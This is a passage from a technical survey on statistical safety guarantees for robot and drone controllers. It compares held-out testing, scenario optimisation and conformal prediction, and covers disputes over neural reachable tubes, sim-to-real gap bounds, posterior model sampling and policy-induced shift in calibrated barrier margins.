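| | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| | 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| Wait-and-judge | 3,000 | none | 3.5% | 5.1% |

Any reasonably even split gave a smaller bound than wait-and-judge, and the regions were about the same size. For the quadrotor, the held-out test took less than a minute, while wait-and-judge took about five and a half hours because it had to solve the problem again with each sample left out in turn.

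These results weaken the argument that testing wastes data, at least for problems like these. The regions had only two or three adjustable widths, and 1,000 samples were enough to fit them, so further samples were more useful for testing. Held-out testing would compare less favourably for a design with many variables and few samples. The comparison also does not include Pick-to-Learn, which gave smaller regions than a held-out test in Paccagnan and colleagues' experiment with the same oscillator.

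Comparing the formulas shows how much weaker the guarantee is when the samples also shape the design. If Pick-to-Learn selects 10 of 1,000 samples, V is at most 2.5 per cent with β = 0.01. If a finished controller fails 10 of 1,000 fresh tests, the bound is 2.0 per cent with the same β. The half-point difference is small compared with the effort of 1,000 extra flights, but the extra tests may take almost no effort in a fast simulator.

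### The dispute over neural reachable tubes

A dispute about safety certificates centres on the order of the decisions. Lin and Bansal wanted to find the starting states from which three cars can avoid colliding. Each car drives at constant speed and is described by two position coordinates and a heading, so the system has nine state variables. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, solves an equation on a grid of states and becomes impractical beyond about five variables.

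Lin and Bansal instead used a neural network to estimate, for each starting state, how close the cars will come to a collision if they steer as well as possible. States with an estimate above a chosen cut-off form the learned safe set, and the rest form the neural reachable tube. Because the network makes errors, the learned safe set can contain some unsafe states.

An earlier version of Lin and Bansal's method could certify only a set in which no simulated run failed, so a few badly estimated states could force the engineer to set a very high cut-off and lose much of the safe set. The new method draws N random states from the learned safe set, simulates the cars under the learned controller and counts the failures, k. Accepting some failures increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed share of safe states only from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent, with β set to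 10^-16.

They derived this guarantee in two ways and got the same binomial formula each time. In the scenario version, they treated the k failures as discarded constraints in a one-variable program. In the conformal version, they set the error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1) and applied Vovk's result for calibration-conditional coverage.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, object to the conformal version because Lin and Bansal calculate the error rate from the number of failures, while Vovk's theorem requires the engineer to choose it before seeing the calibration data. Coppola and Mazo raise a similar objection to a paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal that relies on the same framework, and to a theorem by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager.

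They add that even a level chosen in advance can mislead when the score is only pass or fail. Their example has two calibration samples, which we can think of as two drone landings. A failed landing scores 1 and a successful one scores 0. The engineer sets the conformal threshold at the lower of the two scores. If at least one landing succeeds, the threshold is 0 and the method predicts that the next landing will succeed. If both fail, the threshold is 1 and the method predicts "success or failure", which is always right.

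For this threshold, Vovk's theorem guarantees a coverage of at least 1 − E with confidence E², for any E between 0 and 1. With E = 0.5, at least 25 per cent of calibration sets must produce a prediction that is right at least half the time. Suppose that the drone actually fails 60 per cent of its landings:

| Calibration landings | Probability | Prediction for the next landing | Chance that it is right |
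|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 16% | success | 40% |
| One success, one failure | 48% | success | 40% |
| Two failures | 36% | success or failure | 100% |

The theorem holds because 36 per cent is more than 25 per cent, but only the empty prediction reaches the required coverage. An engineer who sees one success and one failure and concludes with 25 per cent confidence that V is at most 50 per cent is always wrong.

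The example shows that the confidence applies to the whole procedure, which sometimes makes no claim, rather than to any one result. Suppose that after at least one success the engineer claims that V is at most 50 per cent, and after two failures claims nothing. The engineer then makes a false claim in 64 per cent of tests, which is within the 75 per cent that a confidence of 25 per cent allows. A held-out test has the same limitation, because its confidence also averages over all the results the test could have produced.

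Coppola and Mazo recommend the Clopper–Pearson method for bounding a failure rate, but they do not rule out that another form of conformal prediction could do the same job.

The scenario version also has a gap. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the discarding bound requires the number of discarded samples to be fixed in advance, but Lin and Bansal set it after looking at the samples. As written, neither derivation proves the guarantee.

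The disputed numbers still hold for any safe set chosen before the test. Lin and Bansal's formula is the held-out bound, and the proof of that bound is valid even if the engineer counts the failures first. In one of their tests, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states were unsafe. With β = 10^-16, the Clopper–Pearson bound and Lin and Bansal's formula both guarantee that 99.973 per cent of the set is safe. Coppola and Mazo are right about Lin and Bansal's proof, but engineers do not need to withdraw certificates of this kind.

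Choosing the cut-off from the test results requires a further correction, because the engineer tries several sets and keeps the largest one that passes. The correction hardly matters when β is this small. Even if the engineer tests a thousand cut-offs listed in advance, the chance that any of the bounds is false is at most 10^-13.

Lin and Bansal do not appear to have published a reply. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) still lists their conformal method among those that provide probabilistic safety guarantees.

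### Repairing the conformal version

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak ran into the same problem when they compared all three methods. In one version of their paper, they set the conformal error rate after counting the failures, as Lin and Bansal do, and obtain exactly the held-out bound. In a revised version, they repair the argument with a union bound.

A test with N samples can produce from 0 to N failures, so there are N + 1 possible counts. The engineer prepares a conformal statement for each count in advance, with confidence parameter β/(N + 1). The chance that any of these statements is false is then at most β, so the engineer can count the failures and use the matching statement.

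The repair makes the bound higher. In a study of the Duffing oscillator with β = 10^-9, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak report these risk bounds:

| Samples | Held-out test | Repaired conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bound is 24 per cent higher with 1,500 samples and 15 per cent higher with 15,000. For the three cars, the same correction would lower the guaranteed safe share only from 99.973 to 99.972 per cent, because that test used millions of samples. But an engineer who only wants to bound a failure rate has no reason to accept this small loss, because the held-out bounds rise with the number of failures and their proof therefore needs no union bound.

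Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak conclude that the methods are not generally interchangeable. They note that, of the three, only scenario optimisation with discarding both learns a region and provides a guarantee for it. They suggest that scenario optimisation is likely to be better for reachable sets, because conformal prediction needs far more samples to give a high-confidence guarantee.

The experiment behind this last piece of advice compares methods with different guarantees. With 1,047 samples, a risk level of 5 per cent and β = 10^-9, the scenario program discarded 6 samples and reduced the volume of an existing region from 19.56 to 19.53. The conformal procedure reduced it to 16.75, but it used the marginal threshold, which leaves out 51 samples. With a confidence of 1 − 10^-9, a region chosen this way has guaranteed coverage of only about 90 per cent.

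If the engineer asks for 95 per cent coverage with that confidence, the binomial calculation allows 15 discarded samples under either method. The scenario program stopped at 6 because it used a simpler, more cautious formula. With 72,347 samples, the two procedures were much closer in how many they discarded and produced almost identical regions. So the difference in the smaller experiment came from the choice of threshold and formula. Both methods need the same amount of data to adjust a single threshold.

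### Which task suits which method

A held-out test suits a finished controller when the engineer wants to know how often it fails. It gives the lowest bound on the failure rate of the methods in these comparisons and needs no score beyond pass or fail. However, the engineer must be able to collect fresh samples, and the test only evaluates the controller.

Suppose the engineer specifies a landing circle with a radius of 0.5 metres, and 25 of 200 landings miss it. With β = 0.01, the drone will miss the circle on at most about 19 per cent of landings. If the requirement is 10 per cent, the drone has not met it, and the engineer cannot tell from the failure count how large a circle would meet it.

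The engineer can answer that question directly with conformal prediction, using the 190th smallest of the 200 touchdown distances as the circle's radius. Only ten landings missed this circle, just few enough to certify 90 per cent coverage at the same β. Considering every possible radius does not weaken the guarantee, because the engineer chose the position in the list beforehand.

Such a threshold is often more useful than a failure rate when another part of the controller needs a margin. In Calafiore's four-step example, the planner subtracts each step's calibrated error limit from the output limit. A test that reported only how often the predictions were wrong would not provide these margins.

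Scenario optimisation is most useful when the samples have to determine several design variables, particularly when more samples are hard to get. Pick-to-Learn can fill the same role for a neural network.

An engineer can also use the methods one after another. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues fitted their regions with a scenario program and then bounded the risk with a held-out test. Lin and Bansal used simulated outcomes to retrain their network when the first safe set was poor. For a rocket landing while avoiding no-go zones, the original network gave no safe set that met a 99.99 per cent requirement. After retraining, the certified safe set had a volume of 0.19. A better bound could not have produced this result from the original network, because too many of its estimates were wrong.

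None of the three methods limits how far outside the region a failure can land. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* notes that a conformal set can contain a future state with the required probability and still be far from the full reachable set. The same is true of a region that passes a held-out test. If 0.1 per cent of landings end 30 metres from the pad, a circle of half a metre can still contain 99.9 per cent of landings.

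## Can the samples come from a learned model or a simulator?

Lin and Bansal sampled about 3.7 million starting states to certify their three cars, which is only practical in a simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note that most research studies report success rates from only a few real trials, such as 20 to 40. Even 40 passes in a row show only that V is below 7.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

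An engineer can apply every bound described so far to rollouts from a learned model or a simulator, but V is then the failure rate in the model, V_model, rather than the real failure rate, V_true. To conclude anything about V_true, the engineer needs a further assumption about how the model differs from the real drone.

Coverage holds with a learned model if the calibration samples come from the true system, as Hashemi and colleagues' method allows. A worse model then only makes the predicted region larger. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticise methods based on a learned model because their coverage degrades as the model error grows. This is right if the model also generates the calibration samples. Huang and colleagues calibrate on independent trajectories of the system itself, although in their experiments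 that system is also a simulation.

### How far apart the two failure rates can be

For a fixed controller, the model and the true system each produce a distribution of rollouts. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of rollouts. The failed rollouts are one such set, so

V_true ≤ V_model + total variation distance.

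This distance can grow with the length of the rollout. Suppose that, from any given state and input, the model's distribution of the next state is within η of the true one in total variation. The following argument limits the difference after k steps:

1. Start the model and the true system in the same state. Because their next-state distributions differ by at most η, it is possible to pair their random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η.
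2. While the two states agree, the controller gives both systems the same input, so step 1 applies again.
3. The two rollouts are therefore identical for k steps with probability at least (1 − η)^k.
4. Identical rollouts either both pass or both fail. The two failure rates therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)^k.

With η = 0.001, the bound is 0.095 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000 steps. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proved this bound for a broad class of random processes, including those with continuous states, and showed that it is tight.

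V_true reaches the limit in a simple case. Suppose the real drone's motors cut out with probability 0.001 at each step and the model leaves this out. If the drone never fails in any other way, V_model is zero and V_true over 100 steps is 9.5 per cent. A million simulated landings without a failure would show, with β = 10^-6, that V_model is below 0.0014 per cent, but V_true would still be 9.5 per cent. More simulated samples would only make the estimate of V_model more precise.

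The limit is often pessimistic. Suppose random gusts move the drone by about 1 centimetre per step (the standard deviation of Gaussian noise), and the model's only error is a constant bias. A total variation distance of 0.001 per step then corresponds to a bias of 0.025 millimetres. Over 100 steps the distance grows to about 0.01, compared with 0.095 in the worst case, because the effect of a constant bias in Gaussian noise accumulates more slowly.

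But total variation can also exaggerate harmless errors. A bias of 1 millimetre per step would give a distance of 0.38 over 100 steps, even if the controller easily corrected it. Without noise, even the smallest bias gives a distance of 1, which makes the bound useless. Engineers who want to use a model therefore usually describe the gap in other ways.

### Assuming a limit on the gap

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive bounds on failure rates and costs from independent simulated rollouts. Their basic results assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the real robot's random dynamics. They then relax this assumption by letting the real failure rate, V_true, exceed the simulated one by up to α. The bound on V_true becomes the usual binomial bound plus α.

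Ignoring the gap between the simulator and reality can make a certificate much less trustworthy. If the simulator is exact, a controller that fails more than 5 per cent of its landings has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 270 simulated landings. If the controller fails just over 5 per cent of real landings but only 1 per cent of simulated ones, its chance of passing all 270 rises to 6.6 per cent.

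The same correction works for a threshold on a cost or a score. To cover 95 per cent of real landings with α = 0.02, the engineer calibrates a threshold that covers 97 per cent of simulated ones. With α = 0.05 or more, the threshold would have to cover all simulated landings, and no finite threshold can guarantee that without further assumptions.

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To represent reality, they changed the amount of randomness in a simulated four-legged robot's starting state. Whenever the resulting change in the failure rate was within the chosen α, the corrected bound held at least as often as guaranteed. They report no hardware tests.

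The difficulty is choosing α, which they describe as "problem-dependent" and possibly challenging. An engineer could estimate α from real rollouts of the same controller, but estimating the gap directly requires a bound on the real failure rate, and that bound is what the engineer wanted to find. The simulator saves real tests only if the engineer can learn about the gap with less real testing, for example from short experiments or from data that also apply to other controllers.

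### Sampling whole models

Several learned models may fit the recorded flights equally well but predict the next landing differently, and a single model does not capture this uncertainty. Bayesian methods account for it by sampling a model of the dynamics, as well as the noise, for each scenario. The controller has to work in all the scenarios.

Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, developed an early version of this approach for systems whose full state nobody can measure. For a controller that already exists, it works as follows:

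1. Choose a family of models with unknown parameters, and a prior that describes how likely different parameters and starting states are.
2. Update the prior with recorded inputs and measurements. The result is the posterior, which gives more weight to models that explain the record well.
3. Draw K models from the posterior, each with a matching current state, and draw future noise for each one.
4. Run the controller in all K models. If it meets the requirement every time, V is at most 1 − β^(1/K) with confidence 1 − β.

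This is the same zero-failure bound, applied to sampled models instead of test flights. For K = 200 and β = 0.01, the bound is 2.3 per cent.

The guarantee extends to the real system because the proof treats that system as one more draw from the posterior, which makes it exchangeable with the K sampled models given the recorded data. By the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction, the chance that all K models pass and the real system fails is at most 1/(K + 1).

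However, V is now an average over the plausible drones. A V of 5 per cent could mean that every plausible drone fails on 5 per cent of its landings, or that 5 per cent of the drones fail every time and the rest never do. The engineer has only one drone, and in the second case its landings would all succeed or all fail. The guarantee therefore applies to the drone's next rollout, given the data about it, and not to its long-run failure rate.

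Lefringhausen and colleagues also used the sampled models to design a sequence of inputs. Because the design depends on the samples, they counted how many scenarios were enough to determine the inputs and applied the non-convex scenario bound. They tested this on a simulated system with two state variables, only one of which they could measure. Each run used 2,000 noisy measurements and 200 sampled models. The solver found a solution in 81 of 100 runs, and the true system violated the constraints in 4 of those 81, or 4.9 per cent. The average certified bound was 11.0 per cent, with β = 0.01.

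This result is consistent with the guarantee but is not a strict test of it, since 4 failures in 81 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. Finding the bound took more than four hours per run on a single processor core, mostly because the method repeatedly solved the design problem with different scenarios removed.

### Later work on posterior sampling

*Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (Lefringhausen, Springer and Hirche, 2025) extended the approach to measurements taken at irregular times. Its example was a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The controller had to choose insulin doses for six hours that would keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The method inferred three unknown physiological parameters and the two unmeasured state variables from 200 noisy glucose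 readings taken over the previous 12 hours.

With 100 sampled models per patient, the controller kept glucose within the limits for all 100 simulated patients. A conventional controller based on one model failed for 44 of them, but it used fixed, typical values for the three parameters instead of learning them from the patient's data. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of learning about the patient from the benefit of planning for several possible models.

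The central assumption also held by construction in the experiment, because the team drew each patient's parameters from the same prior the method used. They left formal guarantees to future work and suggested testing the finished doses on additional posterior samples as one way to get them.

*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) describes a validation step of this kind. The method splits the posterior samples into two groups, constructs a barrier function from the first and checks it on the second. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), the engineer instead samples possible dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and simulates each one. The theory gives the number of functions needed for the reachable set to contain the true trajectory with high probability. During operation,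 the controller discards functions that new measurements contradict.

### Wrong priors and dependent draws

Real drones are not drawn from the engineer's prior, but a moderately wrong prior weakens the guarantee only to a limited extent. If no kind of drone is more than c times as common in reality as the prior assumes, then no event is more than c times as likely as the prior implies, and the limit of 1/(K + 1) becomes c/(K + 1). With K = 200 and c = 4, the limit rises from about 0.5 to 2 per cent.

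If the prior rules out the real drone's behaviour, c is infinite and no guarantee remains. Suppose every model in the family treats lift as a fixed multiple of the rotor command and so leaves out the ground effect. If all the training flights took place at altitude, the models fit the data very well. More flights at altitude narrow the posterior until all 200 sampled models predict almost the same gentle landing. The certified bound is 2.3 per cent, but the real drone could fail on every landing.

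In one test, Lefringhausen and colleagues used the wrong family of models, replacing the correct terms in the dynamics with generic ones that could only approximate them. They also reduced the number of sampled models to 100. The solver succeeded in 77 of 100 runs, and the true system violated the constraints in 2 of them. They state that no formal guarantee applies in this case.

The result is encouraging, but the generic terms were flexible and produced a wider range of predictions than the correct terms did. This made the controller more cautious, and its average cost was about three times as high. A harder test would use a family of models that is too narrow, so that the sampled models all make similar but wrong predictions. Neither this study nor the diabetes study includes such a test.

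The bound also requires independent draws from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual method, makes each new draw by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar and the first ones depend on where the chain started. Lefringhausen and colleagues discarded the early draws and then kept only one in every 50, after checking that draws that far apart were nearly uncorrelated. They acknowledge that no theory guarantees that a given number of discarded early draws is enough.

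Draws that are too similar weaken the bound. In an extreme case, where 200 draws consist of 50 different models each repeated four times, the correct bound with β = 0.01 is 8.8 per cent instead of 2.3. The sampler can also miss a whole group of plausible models. If two separate groups explain the data equally well and the chain never leaves the first, the draws may look independent while leaving out half of the posterior. Starting several chains from very different models can reveal this problem but cannot rule it out.

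### Measuring the gap on hardware

Another approach is to measure the model error on the real robot and then design for an error of that size. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this in four steps:

1. Send the robot to a random position and give it a random input for a second or two.
2. Compare the robot's state after one model step with the state that the model predicts, and record the distance between them.
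3. Repeat this N times and take the largest distance as the gap. This is a scenario program with one variable, so the zero-failure bound applies.
4. Add a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the model, and test controllers in the resulting simulation.

The gap plays the part of the robustness margin r. Akella and colleagues used the same simple model for two very different machines, the small robots of the Robotarium, a shared test facility at Georgia Tech, and a walking robot with four legs. Both had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the Robotarium tests also included three other moving robots. All the guarantees have 95 per cent confidence:

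| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real observations used to measure the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of model steps with an error below the gap | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Success rate of the chosen controller in simulation | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Upper bound on V from the hardware runs alone | 7.2% | 25.9% |

The controllers worked on hardware without further tuning, which is better evidence than most papers in this field provide. But the 50 runs are too few to confirm a 99 per cent success rate, and the theory does not establish that rate for the real robots either.

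One reason is that the gap applies to a single step, while a run could last up to 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the gap, a union bound over 200 steps gives 100 per cent. With this bound, limiting the total to 1 per cent would require a 0.005 per cent chance per step, and therefore about 60,000 observations. Natraj and colleagues avoid the union bound by measuring the largest error over a whole rollout. A limit that holds for 99 per cent of rollouts then requires 299 real rollouts.

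The simulated disturbances were also independent from step to step, whereas a real model error often has a consistent direction. If nothing corrects them, 100 errors of 1 millimetre in the same direction add up to 10 centimetres, but in random directions they typically add up to about 1 centimetre. A controller that passes a test with random disturbances may therefore fail against a steady error of the same size. A controller designed for the worst case within the measured gap would handle both kinds of error.

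The team also tried at least ten controllers before choosing one, so β must be smaller for each one. With 300 simulated runs per controller, this correction lowers the certified success rate only from 99 to about 98.2 per cent. The random positions and inputs in step 1 may not resemble those the final controller produces, which is a more serious limitation.

### A gap that varies with the state

A single limit on the gap between the simulator and the real system must hold in the worst conditions, so it can make a controller too cautious everywhere else. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead uses a scenario program to fit a function that gives a separate limit for each state and input. It then adds a margin to cover the states between the sampled ones.

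Their work compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator had no randomness. In the noisy simulator, a small wheeled robot collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller from that version, and in none of 1,000 runs with a controller that used the new gap function.

This shows that a gap measured without noise can be too small. The test gives weaker evidence that the extra flexibility helped, because the fitted limits hardly changed with the state or input. The method repeated each combination of state and input 1,000 times to average out the noise, which would rarely be practical on a real robot. Measuring the gap with real data remains future work.

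The formal guarantee also covers only the average trajectory. If gusts push a drone 1 metre left in half of all flights and 1 metre right in the other half, its average path runs down the middle of a corridor 1 metre wide, but every flight hits a wall. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore better evidence of safety than the theorem.

### Pairing real and simulated trials

Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct the simulator's results directly. They run some tests both on the real robot and in simulation, then run many more in simulation only. Their estimate of real performance is

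average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

The second term removes the simulator's bias on average. The team then computes a confidence interval that is valid however poor the simulator is, provided that the paired and additional tests come from the same distribution. A poor simulator makes the interval wider.

They tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them in a container or on a plate. The scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete tasks, and the intervals had 90 per cent confidence:

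| Controller and starting positions | Paired trials | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose controller, four positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose controller, three positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |

In the first test, each trial was the average of five real runs with one object, so the 60 trials required 300 runs. With 700 additional simulations, the interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. In the second test, the team ran up to 50,000 simulations by reusing the same objects, but the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. Beyond that point, the differences between the paired scores determined its width.

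The experiments met the sampling condition only approximately. The real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital collection. The team filtered that collection to make it more similar to the real objects.

When failures are rare, a simulator with exactly the right failure rate can still save no hardware trials, because it also has to predict which runs will fail. Suppose the real and simulated robots each fail in 5 per cent of runs. The simulator saves trials only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results alone, and this requires the simulated robot to fail in more than about half of the runs in which the real robot fails.

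### How many real samples remain necessary

The methods use very different kinds of data from the true system, and their guarantees cover different things:

| Method | Data from the true system | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 299 rollouts without a failure | a real failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Simulation with an assumed gap | none | the real failure rate, if the assumed gap is large enough |
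| Posterior sampling | one record of 2,000 measurements | the next rollout, if the prior is right and the draws are independent |
| Measured gap | 100 to 600 short observations | the error in one model step, at random states and inputs |
| Paired trials | 60 trials | average real performance |

Posterior sampling appears to need the least testing, since one long record can replace hundreds of rollouts. However, the record in that experiment came from a simulated system that belonged to the chosen family of models. Measuring the gap takes more work but requires no complete runs, so the data can be collected without risking a crash. Only the held-out test and the paired trials bound real performance without assuming anything about the model error.

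A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of time on the same robot. One team could use all of it for a held-out test, while others measured the gap, updated a posterior or ran paired trials. The researchers would then fly each certified controller many more times, compare how low the bounds were, and check whether each controller's real failure rate stayed below its bound.

The test should include an effect that the model leaves out, such as the ground effect, because posterior sampling is most likely to be overconfident there. It should also cover several controllers. A held-out test has to be repeated for each one, whereas a measured gap or a posterior might be reused for all of them, and avoiding that repetition could justify the extra assumptions. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

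## Does the guarantee survive the controller built from it?

Akella and colleagues measured the gap between model and robot at random positions and inputs, but the controllers they designed did not select these at random. The same problem arises whenever an engineer calibrates a bound on model error and then builds it into a controller. Suppose the drone's old controller descends gently, and in 200 recorded landings the learned model's error in vertical speed rarely exceeds 0.3 metres per second. The engineer makes 0.3 the robustness margin r of a new controller, which brakes earlier and harder to stay clear of the ground. If the model predicts hard braking poorly, its errors on the new flights will be larger than those in the recorded landings.

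Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the problem as circular. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines the trajectories, and the trajectories determine the model errors from which the engineer estimates the margin. The resulting change in the distribution of trajectories is called policy-induced shift, because control engineers often call a controller a policy.

### How the margin changes the controller

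Let h be a barrier function, such as the drone's height above a minimum, and let f̂(x,u) be the rate at which the learned model expects the state to change. The robust barrier condition is

∇h(x) · f̂(x,u) + γ h(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The first term is the rate at which h changes according to the model, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Suppose the model treats the drone's input as its vertical speed, γ is 2 per second and r is 0.3 metres per second. At 50 centimetres above the minimum height, the controller may command a descent of at most 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7 metres per second. At 15 centimetres it may not command any descent, and at the minimum height it must command a climb of at least 0.3 metres per second.

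A model error of size at most r can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖ r, so the true rate is at least −γh as long as the error stays within r. Then h never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt), and a run that starts safe stays safe. The proof requires a limit only on the errors that occur during the run, not on the errors at every possible state and input, so a margin estimated from sampled runs can be enough.

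The controller usually starts from a nominal input, which might steer straight for the landing pad, and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition. A larger r makes the controller intervene earlier and more strongly. Engineers use a similar condition, with the inequality reversed, for a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target state. The function then shrinks at a chosen rate as long as the error stays within r.

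### A conformal margin

In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) set the margin r by split conformal prediction. They run the true system from random starting states, score each run by its largest model error and use the conformal threshold as r. The barrier or Lyapunov argument applies to any new run whose largest error is within r, so the controller should meet its requirement with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over calibration sets.

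They tested the method on four simulated systems, each with a model fitted to data:

| System | Requirement | Horizon | Tolerated failure rate ε | Margin r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | settle upright | 5 s | 10% | 0.196 |
| Car with adaptive cruise control | keep a safe distance | 5 s | 5% | 0.102 |
| Car moving at constant speed | avoid an obstacle | 10 s | 10% | 0.554 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | settle upright | 5 s | 5% | 0.144 |

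For the last two systems, neural networks represented the barrier and Lyapunov functions. Hsu and Tsukamoto report that the controllers with a margin met the requirement on all four systems, while the same designs without a margin did not. This is good evidence that ignoring model error is dangerous and that a calibrated margin can help.

For their guarantee, Hsu and Tsukamoto explicitly assume that the calibration scores and the score of the new run are exchangeable. They do not require the same inputs in every run, and they suggest reweighting the calibration runs if exchangeability fails, though this reduces coverage. Their theorem is correct if the scores are exchangeable, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that this condition is hard to meet in practice because the controller depends on the calibration result.

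A neural barrier function may satisfy the robust condition only approximately, so Hsu and Tsukamoto collect a second set of runs with the new controller to calibrate the size of the shortfall. They do not recalibrate the model error on these runs, but an engineer who also recorded that error could check whether it was still within the margin.

### A safe system that becomes unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed an example in which the calibrated margin causes the failure. The state x is a single number that must not fall below zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so a positive input lowers x instead of raising it. The model error is −(2 + x)u. Each run lasts 2 seconds and starts from a value of x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

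The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, and the tolerated failure rate is 10 per cent. The example then unfolds as follows:

1. Under the constant input, x rises in every run, so the system is always safe.
2. The error is largest at the end of the run, when it equals 0.3 × (1 + (1 + x₀)e^0.6) for a run that starts at x₀. The values range from 0.85 to 1.39.
3. The 90th percentile corresponds to x₀ = 0.9, which gives a margin r of about 1.34.
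4. With h = x and γ = 0.5, the robust condition becomes u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The new controller therefore applies an input between 0.84 and 1.34 wherever the run starts.
5. The model predicts that this raises x. In the true system it lowers x at a rate of at least 1.34 per second, and every run leaves the safe set within about 0.63 seconds.

The failure occurs because the new controller applies a stronger input than the calibration runs did, and the error is proportional to the input. As soon as the new controller takes over, the error is between 2.5 and 2.7, about twice the margin. An unlucky calibration set is not the cause, because the margin in step 3 is the exact percentile.

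A larger margin makes matters worse, because the controller then pushes harder in the wrong direction. No margin works in this example, since for every r the error exceeds r in more than 10 per cent of the runs of the controller built with that r. Yet the controller with r = 0 is safe, because its input is never positive while x is in the safe set. A controller can therefore be safe even when no certificate based on model error is available for it.

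In this example, the calibration runs were all safe and the guaranteed coverage was 90 per cent, but the actual coverage was zero. The loss of coverage therefore has no general limit, although a model that gets the direction of control wrong is an extreme case that an engineer would probably notice.

### Recalibrating with an allowance for change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a repair that proceeds in episodes. In each episode, the engineer runs the current controller on the true system, calibrates a threshold q for the model error observed, and chooses the margin for the next controller. This threshold is valid only for the current controller, so the next margin must include an allowance M for how much the error may grow when the controller changes.

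This step is a form of adversarially robust conformal prediction, which protects a threshold against a worst-case change in each score. If, from every starting state, the new controller's largest error is at most M above the old one's, then the new error is at most q + M whenever the old error is at most q. The old error is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε, so the new error is at most q + M with at least that probability. This guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set.

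To find M, they use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 2, moving its argument by 0.1 changes its value by at most 0.2. Their conditions are:

- The true dynamics change by at most L_x per unit of state and L_u per unit of input.
- The learned model has similar limits, so the model error also changes by at most L_ex per unit of state and L_eu per unit of input.
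- The controller's input changes by at most L_π per unit of state and L_r per unit of margin.
- For every margin under consideration, all runs stay in a bounded region where these limits hold.

Let D be the largest difference between the inputs that the two controllers would choose in the same state. The allowance then follows in three steps:

1. Both runs start in the same state. The gap between them grows at a rate of at most L_u D plus Λ times the current gap, where Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.
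2. After a time T, the gap is therefore at most D (L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1).
3. The model error differs between the runs because both the states and the inputs differ. Adding the two effects shows that the largest error changes by at most K D, where

K = L_eu + (L_ex + L_eu L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1).

Changing the margin from r_old to r changes the inputs by at most L_r |r − r_old|. With κ = K L_r, the new margin must satisfy

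r ≥ q + κ |r − r_old|.

If κ is less than 1, the smallest solution is

- r = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) when q is at least r_old
- r = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) when q is smaller than r_old.

For example, if the old margin is 0.5 and κ = 0.3, a threshold of 0.64 gives a new margin of 0.70, because the change of 0.2 requires an allowance of 0.06. With a threshold of 0.37, the margin falls only to 0.40, because the change of 0.1 requires an allowance of 0.03.

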